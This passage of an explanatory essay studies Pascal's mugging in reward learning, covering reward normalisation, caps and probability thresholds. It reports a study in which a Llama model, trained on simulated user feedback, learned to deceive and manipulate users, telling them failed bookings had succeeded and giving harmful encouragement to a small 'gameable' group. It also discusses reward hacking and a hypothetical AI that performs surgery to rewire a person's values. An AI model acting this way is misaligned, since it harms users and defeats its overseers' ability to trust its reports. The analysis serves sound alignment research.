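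In our example, an answer that beats the reference by 5 points gets a reward of 0.993 under the logistic function. An answer that beats it by a million points gets almost exactly 1, which is less than 0.007 more. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At Fu and colleagues' β of 0.005, the ratio of the million-point answer's probability to the 5-point answer's would grow by a factor of less than four, so the million-point answer would remain extremely rare.

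According to Fu and colleagues, the original failure happened because very large rewards are hard for the critic, the part of PPO that predicts future rewards, to learn, and its errors then make the policy change too abruptly. They do not attribute the failure to heavy tails. The benefit of the logistic reward also varied, as Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either kind of reward. The logistic reward did little to improve the best version of a model reached during training. Its main advantage was that models stayed good for longer, so developers did not have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

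A bounded reward can still be inaccurate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, in which the reward mixes true quality with a misleading feature.

| Original probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A policy that maximises the reward always gives the third answer, which is the worst, because its reward is 0.02 higher than the best answer's. The policy chooses this rare answer even though its reward isn't enormous, because nothing in this example penalises the policy for making it common. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this more ordinary error by steering training towards policies for which the reward model is more accurate, and reports better results than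 with a KL penalty.

### Learning to manipulate a few users

Some developers also train on feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up, which a model can affect by influencing the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and simulated users. In each round, the model talked to other language models, which played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

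In the four settings tested, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, tried to book tickets through a faulty tool, wanted advice on a risky action such as trying smoking, or asked political questions. Although the model had already been through safety training, within a few rounds it began to encourage harmful urges, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the risks of harmful actions, and agree with extreme political views.

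The advice setting resembles the heroin example. The users were undecided about a harmful action, but those who took it enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to push users towards the action, which produced the approval that its training rewarded. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic.

In the therapy setting, they then made only 2 per cent of users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement and to treat the other 98 per cent properly. It still targeted the gameable users when their descriptions no longer said that they were gullible.

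A small probability matters here for a different reason than in the mugging. Suppose, with our own numbers, that 2 per cent of users are gameable and approve of 90 per cent of harmful replies and 50 per cent of honest ones, while other users approve of 10 and 80 per cent. Giving everyone honest replies earns 79.4 per cent approval, and giving everyone harmful replies earns 11.6 per cent. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives harmful replies only to the gameable users earns 80.2 per cent. It does not need an enormous reward to make up for the 98 per cent of users who are not gameable, because it can recognise them and reply honestly.

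The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing in safety data, up to three quarters of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. Removing harmful conversations from the training data with GPT-4o-mini worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect and fits Arbital's pattern of the nearest unblocked strategy. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the manipulative models, and showed no difference at all when only 2 per cent of users were gameable.

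The experiment involved no real users, so it shows what this kind of training can produce but not how common the result is. Real products have had related problems, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) cites OpenAI's disclosure that year about sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, as an example of the risks of learning from user feedback. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies real people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours learning what each user wants but warns that the same knowledge would reveal which arguments and emotional appeals work best on that person.

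### Whether any model has reasoned its way into a mugging

Nobody seems to have traced misbehaviour in a language model to expected-value reasoning over improbable rewards. The failures above have simpler explanations. Fu and colleagues' policies encountered errors during training and were reinforced for exploiting them, and Williams and colleagues' model learned which replies certain users liked.

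Training can produce such behaviour without any deliberation by the model. In *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who studies deception in RLHF, told the interviewer Daniel Filan that his group's definition of deception does not depend on whether an AI can reason about a person's beliefs. An AI meets the definition if it learns by trial and error to do things that mislead people and improve its ratings.

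When Williams and colleagues let their model write out its reasoning in private, the text almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and in rare cases included openly harmful motives. Justifying a reply as good for the user is different from justifying it by a small chance of an enormous reward. But written reasoning may misrepresent how a model reaches its answer, so it cannot by itself show whether such a chance influenced the replies.

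Experiments with gambles test more directly how models treat improbable prizes. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 language models how much they would pay to play the St Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player wins 2 dollars if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds 1 dollar to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so the total is infinite.

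Depending on the sampling setting, 25 or 26 of the models named a finite price, and the median was 10 or 20 dollars. But when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, for an expected value of 21 dollars, 25 or 26 models bid according to that value. People would be expected to offer less for the limited game than for the original, because the limit removes the largest prizes.

The limited game is closer to Armstrong's mugging because its stakes are finite. It pays about a million dollars if the first head comes on the twentieth toss, which has a probability of about one in a million. A bid of 21 dollars counts that prize at its full expected value. The models may simply have recognised a textbook exercise, since the bids were hypothetical and the researchers had turned off extended reasoning in most models.

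Other tests give mixed evidence. In a gambling task reported in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), language models treated unlikely events as even less likely than they were, which would protect them from a mugging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models choosing which contracts to accept acted roughly like expected-utility maximisers, given their own estimates of success. Those contracts involved completing tasks for a profit, and none offered a tiny chance of an astronomical reward.

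## Capping or rescaling the rewards

Because behaviour does not reveal the scale of a reward function, designers are free to shrink the enormous number that makes Armstrong's AI operate. They could divide every reward function by some measure of its size, or forbid total rewards above a limit. In *Pascal's mugging in reward learning*, Armstrong suggests dividing each reward function by V*, the most reward the AI could obtain under it.

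### Dividing by the best attainable value

After this division, the AI's best achievable score is exactly 1 under every hypothesis. The derivation below is ours and assumes that the person is rational, so their ordinary life already reaches V*(R_STA), and that Ω is larger than V*(R_STA).

Let v = V(R_STA, π_MAX)/V*(R_STA), the fraction of the person's standard reward that survives the surgery. Under the standard reward, leaving them alone is now worth 1 and surgery is worth v. Under the twisted reward, surgery is worth 1 and leaving them alone is worth V*(R_STA)/Ω. The AI operates if

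ε + (1 − ε)v > εV*(R_STA)/Ω + (1 − ε),

which rearranges to

ε(1 − V*(R_STA)/Ω) > (1 − ε)(1 − v).

Suppose ε is one in a million, the ordinary life is worth 100, Ω is one trillion and v is 0. Before the division, surgery has an expected value of one million, compared with 100 for leaving the person alone. After the division, the expected values are one millionth for surgery and almost 1 for leaving the person alone. A larger Ω makes no difference, because the left side of the condition can never exceed ε.

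The AI's choice now depends on how much the surgery harms the person, as measured by the standard reward. When Ω is very large, the AI operates only if ε is greater than (1 − v)/(2 − v).

| Fraction of the standard reward that survives (v) | The AI operates if ε is above |
|---|---|
| −10 | about 92% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | about 9% |
| 0.99 | about 1% |
| 0.999999 | about one in a million |
| 1 | 0 |

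At v = 0, the threshold is one half, as in the heroin example. At v = 1, the rewired person scores as well on the standard reward as before, so any ε above zero is enough. Dividing by V* therefore prevents surgery that stops someone from eating, but not surgery that only makes a rational person easier to please. The AI also still has a motive to make an irrational person rational, because dividing R_STA by a positive number doesn't change which life scores highest.

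The division works only if V* is positive. In the example of the old letters, if the letters are keepsakes, the best the household AI can do is leave them alone. That is worth 0, and the AI cannot divide by 0. If the best attainable value were −5, dividing by it would turn the worst outcome into the best.

A hypothesis can also include a huge penalty instead of a huge reward. Suppose a reward function assigns 1 to surgery and −1 trillion to leaving the person alone. The person's behaviour cannot rule this function out. Its V* is 1, so the division changes nothing. If the function has a one-in-a-million probability, it lowers the expected reward of leaving the person alone by a million units.

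### A hard cap

A cap combined with a floor limits threats as well as promises. In the usual example, a limit of 100 million prevents the surgery, but that figure depends on ε, so designers would need a good estimate of ε to choose a cap.

For a cap to protect the person, someone must also fix the scale of the learned reward first. Suppose the cap is one million and ε is one in a million. The twisted reward can then contribute at most 1 to the expected value of surgery, which is too little if the ordinary life is worth 100. But a learner could represent the same preferences with numbers a thousand times smaller. The ordinary life would then be worth 0.1, and the AI would operate under the same cap.

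A low cap causes a different problem. Suppose the designers cap every total at 100, and the person's ordinary life is worth 150, except for a one in a thousand chance that an accident reduces it to 50. Surgery would remove the risk but leave them with a life worth 120. Since the cap counts both 150 and 120 as 100, an AI maximizing the expected capped total would choose surgery, even though the person's expected total before the cap is higher without it.

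| Option | Average without a cap | Average with a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 149.9 | 99.95 |
| Operate | 120 | 100 |

With the cap, the AI gives up 30 units of real value to remove a very small risk, and it would do so even if ε were zero. An AI close to its cap can gain only a better chance of reaching it, and the cap doesn't limit how much effort the AI spends on that.

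Designers could instead make rewards level off gradually. If a total reward of x counts as 100(1 − e^(−x/100)), leaving the person alone is worth about 77.6 and surgery about 69.9, so the AI leaves them alone. The designers must still choose a scale, which determines how quickly the rewards level off.

### Fixing the scale once or updating it

Armstrong doubts that dividing by V* would always work if the AI does it only once, at the beginning. V* depends on what the AI can do, and the AI may learn much more about that later. But he warns that updating the scale would make the AI inconsistent over time. He gives no example, so the two below are ours.

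Suppose the AI sees a one in a billion chance of discovering a surgical technique worth a trillion under the twisted reward. Without it, the best the AI can do is leave the person alone, which is worth 100. At the start, V* for the twisted reward is about 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, and the AI divides the reward by that. If it then discovers the technique, surgery is worth about 909 million under the rescaled twisted reward, or 909 after multiplying by ε. Leaving the person alone is worth about 1, so the AI operates. If it had divided again after the discovery, by the new V*, surgery would have been worth only a millionth.

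Updating has its own problem. Suppose an AI is 60 per cent sure that its owner cares only about gardens and 40 per cent sure that they care only about music. A large garden would be worth 100 to an owner who cares about gardens, and a small one would be worth 20. Only the large garden needs a permit, which the AI has a 50 per cent chance of getting. A recital would be worth 10 to an owner who cares about music. The best attainable value is therefore 10 for music and 60 for gardens, the average of 100 and 20.

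| Plan if the permit is refused | Value on the original scale | Value after updating the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Small garden | 0.6 × 20/60 = 0.2 | 0.6 × 20/20 = 0.6 |
| Recital | 0.4 × 10/10 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 10/10 = 0.4 |

Before it hears about the permit, the AI prefers to hold the recital if the permit is refused. Once the permit is refused, it prefers the small garden, although it has learned nothing new about its owner. It would therefore pay in advance for a recital booking that takes effect if the permit is refused, and then pay again to cancel it.

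Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, face the same choice in moral philosophy. They note that if a decision-maker updates the scale, she may have to choose one option knowing she will wish she had chosen another. They prefer to fix the scale using her fundamental prior, the probabilities she assigns before seeing any evidence. This avoids the inconsistency, but it doesn't solve the problem with the surgical technique, which the AI's prior made very improbable.

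A commenter on Armstrong's *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* described, but did not resolve, a conflict between two requirements for combining candidate sets of values. Nobody should be able to favour one set by adding impossible outcomes that are extremely good or bad under a rival set. But before anyone knows which outcomes are impossible, an efficient method must not depend on which ones turn out to be attainable.

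### Moral theories with large stakes

Philosophers face the same arithmetic as in Pascal's mugging when they are unsure which moral theory is correct. A common proposal is to maximise expected choice-worthiness, where choice-worthiness is the strength of a theory's reasons for choosing an option. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger of this approach with a firefighting robot. The robot can go left, where it has a 50 per cent chance of helping to save four people, or right, where it will certainly help save one.

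| Theory | Probability | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 99% | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology (a duty to save anyone in immediate danger) | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choice-worthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, against a theory it considers 99 per cent likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a case with the same ε as the surgery example. Someone is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism but gives the remaining probability to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If a life has the same value under both views, she should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

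Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want theories with equal probability to have equal influence, which they call the principle of equal say. One candidate method is range normalisation, which gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. They reject it using the example of Sophie, who is 99 per cent sure of a capped utilitarianism and 1 per cent sure of a view that absolutely forbids lying. The utilitarian value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad on the anti-lying view as ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family.

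Range normalisation can make the AI favour surgery again in the same way. Suppose, in our own example, that the AI could also cause a disaster worth −1 billion under both the standard and the twisted reward. The 100 units that surgery destroys are then about one ten-millionth of the standard reward's range. If Ω is a trillion, surgery gains almost the whole range under the twisted reward. With ε at one in a million, the expected gain is about ten times the expected loss.

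Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour variance normalisation, which rescales theories so that their scores all have the same variance, a measure of how widely a theory's scores spread around their average. One of their arguments is geometric and treats each theory as a point whose coordinates are its scores for the options. A theory that scores every option equally has no influence, and the distance from any other theory to the nearest such point is proportional to its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Making these distances equal therefore makes the variances equal. Other distance measures lead to other methods, including range normalisation. A second argument, based on how much a tiny increase in a theory's probability would improve decisions by that theory's standards, also leads to variance normalisation.

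We can test variance normalisation on the surgery. Let p be the weight of surgery among all the options the AI might have, and ignore the much smaller differences between the other options under the twisted reward. The twisted reward then has a standard deviation of about Ω√(p(1 − p)), so surgery scores about 1/√(p(1 − p)) standard deviations above the other options, however large Ω is. Suppose that, under the standard reward, surgery is 1 standard deviation worse than leaving the person alone.

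| Weight of surgery among the options (p) | Its lead under the twisted reward, in standard deviations | Lead × ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 million | 1 |
| 1 in 100 trillion | 10 million | 10 |

The AI therefore operates if p is below about one in a trillion. Variance normalisation removes the influence of Ω but gives extra influence to reward functions that single out a very rare option. The result also depends on how designers list the options. In *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, Armstrong notes that variance normalisation, unlike range normalisation, changes when someone adds copies of an existing option. In our example, listing every option except the surgery a hundred times would multiply the surgery's lead by about ten.

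Szabo and colleagues object to rescaling in general. They argue that the stakes really are enormous under a ban on torture that holds whatever the consequences, so nobody can simply normalise them away. They would change the averaging rule instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a related objection, that we owe fairness to people and not to theories. Both objections seem weaker against rescaling R_MAX, because its enormous number may come only from the designers' list of allowed functions.

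They are stronger for rewards that describe real differences in importance, like the value of the keepsakes. If the household AI gives each hypothesis the same range within the decision about the letters, throwing them out has an expected gain of 0.99 and an expected loss of 0.01, so the AI destroys them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid this by normalising over all the decisions someone might face. If both hypotheses about the owner have a range of 10,000 across the whole household, the expected gain falls to 0.000099 and the expected loss to 0.0005, so the AI keeps the letters.

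Normalising each decision separately can also produce cycles. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The first ranks C above B above A, the second A above C above B, and the third B above A above C. When a decision has only two options, normalisation reduces it to a majority vote weighted by probability. B then beats A by 70 to 30, C beats B by 70 to 30, and A beats C by 60 to 40.

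### Voting among theories in a gridworld

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) tested such methods on learning agents. They built four small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit X people. Depending on the version, the agent can divert it towards a bystander, push a large man in front of it, lie to a guard who protects the man, or trigger a doomsday event. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm that the agent causes. During training, they varied X between 1 and 10, along with the probabilities of the theories.

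The researchers compared two ways of combining the theories. In Nash voting, a separate learner for each theory spends a fixed budget of votes for or against actions. The agent then multiplies those votes by the theory's probability. In variance voting, each theory's votes are its actual expected scores, divided by their typical standard deviation.

| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
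| More people in the trolley's path | No effect in a single trolley problem | Makes the agent readier to divert the trolley |
| A compromise between the theories' favourite actions | Almost never chosen | Chosen when the probabilities are close |
| A doomsday option that neither theory favours | No effect | Often stops the agent from diverting the trolley |

Nash voting ignored the stakes because each learner cast all its votes for its favourite action, however little it stood to gain. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, the learners saved some votes for the second, so the stakes affected the outcome.

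Rescaling causes the doomsday result because doomsday scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Including it increases the utilitarian standard deviation far more, which shrinks the utilitarian votes on everything else. By our calculation for a single decision with equal probabilities, the agent diverts the trolley to save more than about six people when doomsday is unavailable, but would not do so even for 30 when it is available. An AI capable of brain surgery could probably cause many disasters, and having those options could weaken the standard reward's vote against the surgery in the same way.

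Variance voting can also fail to settle on a policy, because the variances depend on the situations the agent meets, which depend on its policy. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case with two equally probable theories in which taking action 0 gives them variances of 1,252 and 1,300. The theory with the smaller variance has the stronger vote and favours action 1. Taking action 1 reverses the variances, so action 0 wins the next vote, and the agent keeps switching between the two. This cycling did not happen in the four trolley problems. The researchers expect that a policy choosing each action half the time would be stable, but they did not test it.

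Nash voting would give the twisted reward little power over the surgery. With ε at one in a million, its entire budget counts for only about a millionth of the standard reward's, so the standard reward's learner needs to save only slightly more than that to outvote it on the surgery. But Ecoffet and Lehman worry that a theory's learner might create emergencies to make its rivals spend their votes.

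They also reject a lottery in which each theory's chance of controlling the agent equals its probability. If the agent repeats the draw at every step, even a very improbable theory will eventually control it. A twisted reward with a one in a million chance of control at each step would have about a 63 per cent chance of making the agent order surgery within a million steps.

### Rescaling in language models and newer ethical agents

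Language model developers now use variance normalisation for a more practical reason, since they often train on several rewards at once. GRPO, a common training method, draws a group of answers to each prompt and adds up each answer's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that the reward with the largest variance dominates the result. They asked models to translate English into easily readable Japanese and rewarded both accuracy and readability. After GRPO training, a Llama model answered one request with a simplified sentence in English instead of Japanese, and the answer scored 0.99 for readability.

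Ichihara and colleagues normalise each reward separately before adding them. GPT-4o-mini then compared the translations with those of the model before this training.

| Model | Win rate with GRPO | Win rate with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 66.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Llama | 35.6% | 68.8% |

The gains are large, although the judge was another language model. Normalising each reward separately also limits the influence of extreme scores. In a group of eight answers, no score can be more than √7, or about 2.6, standard deviations above the average. If the other seven answers score 0, a score of a trillion therefore has no more influence than a score of ten. But under GRPO, the trillion would leave the other rewards with almost no influence on that group.

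Even after rescaling, some objectives are easier to achieve than others. *GDPO* (2026), which also normalises each reward separately, reports that a model may still concentrate on the easiest objective whatever weights the developers assign. R_MAX is an easy objective in this sense, since the AI chooses it partly because a rewired person can maximise it easily. One solution the paper describes is to give the easier reward only after a harder one passes a threshold. In the surgery case, the twisted reward would then count only if the standard reward stayed high enough. This would rule out starving the person, but the AI could still make them easier to please.

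Giving one reward strict priority over another has the same limit. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) can rank moral theories so that a higher one always takes precedence, and needs no common scale between ranks. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) points out that such an order keeps the values' relative importance the same everywhere. If the standard reward came first, no Ω could outweigh a loss under it, but the twisted reward would still break ties, such as surgery with v = 1.

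Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, adjust the probabilities rather than the scores, separately for each action. Their firefighting robot has too little time to predict the long-term effects of saving a store of insulin, so it gives utilitarianism less weight when it evaluates that action. Designers could similarly reduce the weight of the twisted reward for any action that alters a person. But a fixed reduction only raises the threshold for Ω. If they made ε a million times smaller for surgery, the AI would still perform it once Ω exceeded about 100 trillion.

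Giving a theory different weights for different actions can also make an agent reject an action that every theory prefers. In an example of our own, one theory gives action A 10 points and action B 9, and another gives A 2 points and B 1. If the first theory has a weight of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and the second has the remaining weight, A scores 2.8 and B scores 8.2, so the agent chooses B. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods has this property. They regard it as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a pattern found in each, and not necessarily as a fault.

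## Ignoring small probabilities and other decision rules

Making ε smaller only raises the stake at which the AI operates. If the AI treated ε as exactly zero, no stake would be high enough to make it operate. An AI that did not maximise expected reward might never compare ε with Ω. Such remedies change how the AI decides but leave the rewards unbounded.

Most of the examples below use the same surgery as before. The person's ordinary life is worth 100, the rewired life is worth −1,000 under the standard reward and 2 billion under the twisted reward, and ε is one in a million. An AI that maximises expected reward values the surgery at about 1,000, so it operates.

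### Treating small probabilities as zero

Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that we should discount very small probabilities to zero in decisions, whatever the stakes. Otherwise, he warns, in some situations we will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, compares Monton's threshold for discounting with two much older ones.

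| Proposed by | Threshold | Basis | The AI with ε at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day | leaves the person alone |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the daily risk of death at 47 and at 37 | leaves the person alone |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | A personal choice, within reason | operates |

With either of the older thresholds, the AI compares −1,000 with 100 and leaves the person alone, no matter how large Ω is. Monton's threshold is two billion times smaller than ε, so it gives no protection here.

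A threshold also makes the AI's choice depend on how its designers divide up the hypotheses. Suppose, with our own numbers, that the threshold is one in ten million. If the designers list the twisted reward as a single hypothesis with a probability of one in a million, it is above the threshold and the AI operates. If they instead list 20 versions that score life after surgery slightly differently, each has a probability of one in 20 million, so the AI ignores them all and does not operate.

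Splitting the standard reward has the opposite effect. The designers could list 20 million versions of it that differ only in how much the person likes certain songs. Each version would fall below the threshold, and if the twisted reward were not split, it would be the only hypothesis the AI considered.

Treating outcomes with the same utility as one outcome, a possible solution Kosonen mentions, would not group the 20 versions together, because their scores differ slightly. Beckstead and Thomas (2020) describe a better solution, tail discounting, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. The agent ranks the possible results of each option from worst to best. It sets aside the results at each end whose combined probability is no greater than the threshold, and uses them only to break ties. Only the two most generous of the 20 versions fall in the tail. The other 18 still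 add about 1,800 to the value of surgery, so the AI operates, as it did when there was one version. If the threshold is one in 100,000, all 20 are in the tail and the AI leaves the person alone.

The tie-breaker brings back a different operation, surgery that only makes a rational person easier to please. This surgery leaves the person's standard reward unchanged, so the twisted reward breaks the tie and the AI operates. Without a tie-breaker, the AI would treat a tiny chance of a prize the same as no chance at all. With or without the tie-breaker, the rule does not stop the AI from making an irrational person rational, because that gain does not depend on ε.

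Ignoring small probabilities can also be dangerous in ordinary life. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that an agent who excludes improbable states will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one if both have the same excluded probability. Small risks also add up across people. In Kosonen's example, someone fires into the air at a celebration. Each person in the crowd enjoys the noise and has a negligible chance of being hit, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. An AI that ignored a one in a million risk of death from a medicine could recommend it to ten million people, and about ten of them would die.

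Kosonen thinks money pumps may be the most serious problem for all forms of discounting. A money pump is a series of choices through which an agent pays for something it could have had for nothing. An agent that discounts small probabilities is vulnerable because a compound gamble can push a probability below the threshold.

The surgery case provides an example. Suppose the threshold is again one in ten million, and the AI has a one in 1,000 chance of acquiring a surgical robot. The chance that the robot arrives and the twisted reward is correct is one in a billion, so the AI ignores it and prefers to leave the person alone even if the robot arrives. But once the robot has arrived, the chance that the twisted reward is correct is one in a million, which is above the threshold, so the AI operates. If it foresees this, it expects 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 98.9 without a lock on the robot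 and 100 with one. It would therefore sacrifice up to 1.1 units for the lock, although it could choose not to operate. The example also shows that an AI that exercises restraint now may not continue to do so.

Some philosophers would drop hypotheses that the agent knows to be false instead of using a fixed threshold. Kosonen describes a similar trap for this rule. A player holds a lottery ticket that pays a modest prize for at least five correct numbers, and she does not know whether it will lose. Another ticket pays a great prize for seven correct numbers, but she knows it will lose, so she treats it as worthless. If she learns that five of her numbers are correct, she will no longer know that the second ticket will lose, and she will gladly swap her ticket for it. She would therefore pay now to prevent a swap that she could later refuse for free.

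Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for discounting small probabilities leads either to verdicts as extreme as those it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with context does not avoid this problem.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of the value of gambles has at least one of three unattractive properties:

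- **Recklessness:** for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, some finite payoff at that probability is better than the sure one.
- **Timidity:** for any reduction in probability, however slight, there is some gamble for which no increase in the payoff would make up for it.
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, so the person almost certainly dies soon afterwards.

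Someone who is never timid will always accept some exchange of this kind. If their preferences are also transitive, they must prefer the last ticket to the first, which is recklessness. The only ways to avoid this are to refuse one of the exchanges or to reject transitivity.

The surgical AI is reckless when it maximises an unbounded expected reward. An AI that refuses the surgery whatever Ω is must be timid or intransitive. By our calculation, about 13,800 successive cuts of 0.1 per cent reduce a probability from certainty to one in a million. If the AI's preferences are transitive, at some point in this sequence it must reject a surgery with a slightly lower probability of reward, however much larger the reward is.

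Beckstead and Thomas construct a case that starts with modest payoffs, where timidity may seem less reasonable than it does when payoffs are already enormous. A machine has a 10 per cent chance of starting, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. Engineers modify it so that it saves 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the times it starts and 999 lives the rest. They then repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Every change looks like a clear improvement, yet a timid theory may rank the final machine no higher than the first.

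Timid theories can also give too much weight to far-fetched hypotheses. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records show a long and happy past, though historians cannot rule out that an earlier generation falsified them. If value has an upper limit and the records are true, the world is already so close to the limit that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may then be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the records are false. Limiting the AI's rewards would therefore not always stop improbable hypotheses from determining its choices.

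Recklessness leads to a different paradox. For any reckless theory, there is a gamble with finite payoffs that is better, according to the theory, than each of its possible results. Whatever an agent following the theory won, it would give up the prize to play again. With a few further assumptions, a reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, our descendants could build a utopia but instead spend nearly all their resources researching infinite payoffs that they are almost sure are impossible.

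Their result about moral uncertainty applies most directly to reward learning. Suppose that every theory an agent considers ranks simple gambles by expected utility, that the agent does so too, and that it goes along with the theories whenever they all agree. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

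u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where every weight is positive. Unless the theories happen to cancel exactly, one unbounded utility function is enough to make u unbounded and the agent reckless. The reward-learning AI's average over its hypotheses is a sum of this form. Designers therefore cannot make the AI cautious by giving it a bounded standard reward, because a single unbounded twisted reward, however improbable, makes the whole average reckless.

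### Accepting the gamble

Given these drawbacks, one might accept recklessness. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defends a closely related view called fanaticism. It holds that for any probability ε above zero and any value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

Wilkinson begins with a donor who has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. A malaria charity would certainly save one life with the money. The other would use it to research computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, with a tiny chance of eventually creating infinitely many blissful lives. Most people would choose the malaria charity, but Wilkinson distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate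 of 1 in a million.

In his arguments, he does not assume that people should maximise expected value. One argument is a dilemma for anyone who rejects fanaticism, and we can work through it with the surgical AI's probabilities. Suppose the AI prefers a sure reward of 100 to a one in a million chance of any reward, however large. We can then consider how it treats smaller sure rewards.

1. Perhaps a large enough gamble can beat a smaller sure reward. Suppose a one in a million chance of 10 billion is better than a sure 1. If we multiply all the rewards by 100, the AI must choose between a one in a million chance of a trillion and a sure 100, and it now takes the sure reward. The probabilities and proportions are the same, but the verdict has changed.
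2. Perhaps no gamble at one in a million can beat any sure reward, even a trillionth of a point. We can then divide the probabilities between one in a million and certainty into tiny steps. Somewhere there must be two neighbouring steps, say 20 and 20.0001 per cent, where no reward at the lower probability beats any reward at the higher one. The AI would not prefer a 20 per cent chance of an astronomical number of happy lives to a 20.0001 per cent chance of a moment's pleasure.

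Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism. The first result's dependence on scale is especially awkward in reward learning, because an arbitrary choice of unit could determine whether the AI operates.

Wilkinson also argues that if adding the same value to every possible outcome can reverse a decision, then what we should do now may depend on things nobody can change, such as how happy people were in ancient Egypt. A reward-learning AI with a cap has this problem. In the earlier example with a cap of 100, the AI performed surgery to remove a one in a thousand risk of an accident. If the person's childhood had been 50 units worse, the AI would have left them alone, because doing so would have had an average capped value of 99.9 and surgery only 70. Wilkinson argues that even someone who avoids this dependence must, if they reject fanaticism, accept a milder one in which uncertainty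 about the distant past affects the choice.

Accepting fanaticism does not by itself justify the surgery. Wilkinson assumes that we can measure the value of outcomes in common units, such as lives of equal worth. The surgical AI must also assume that a rewired life worth 2 billion points under the twisted reward is 20 million times as valuable as the person's ordinary life. It may have no basis for this except that its designers allowed a reward function with large numbers. A fanatic could therefore fund the positronium research and still reject the surgery. But if the AI treats the 2 billion points as real value, fanaticism gives it no reason to reject the surgery. Philosophers are still debating fanaticism, for example in Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (*Ethics*, 2024).

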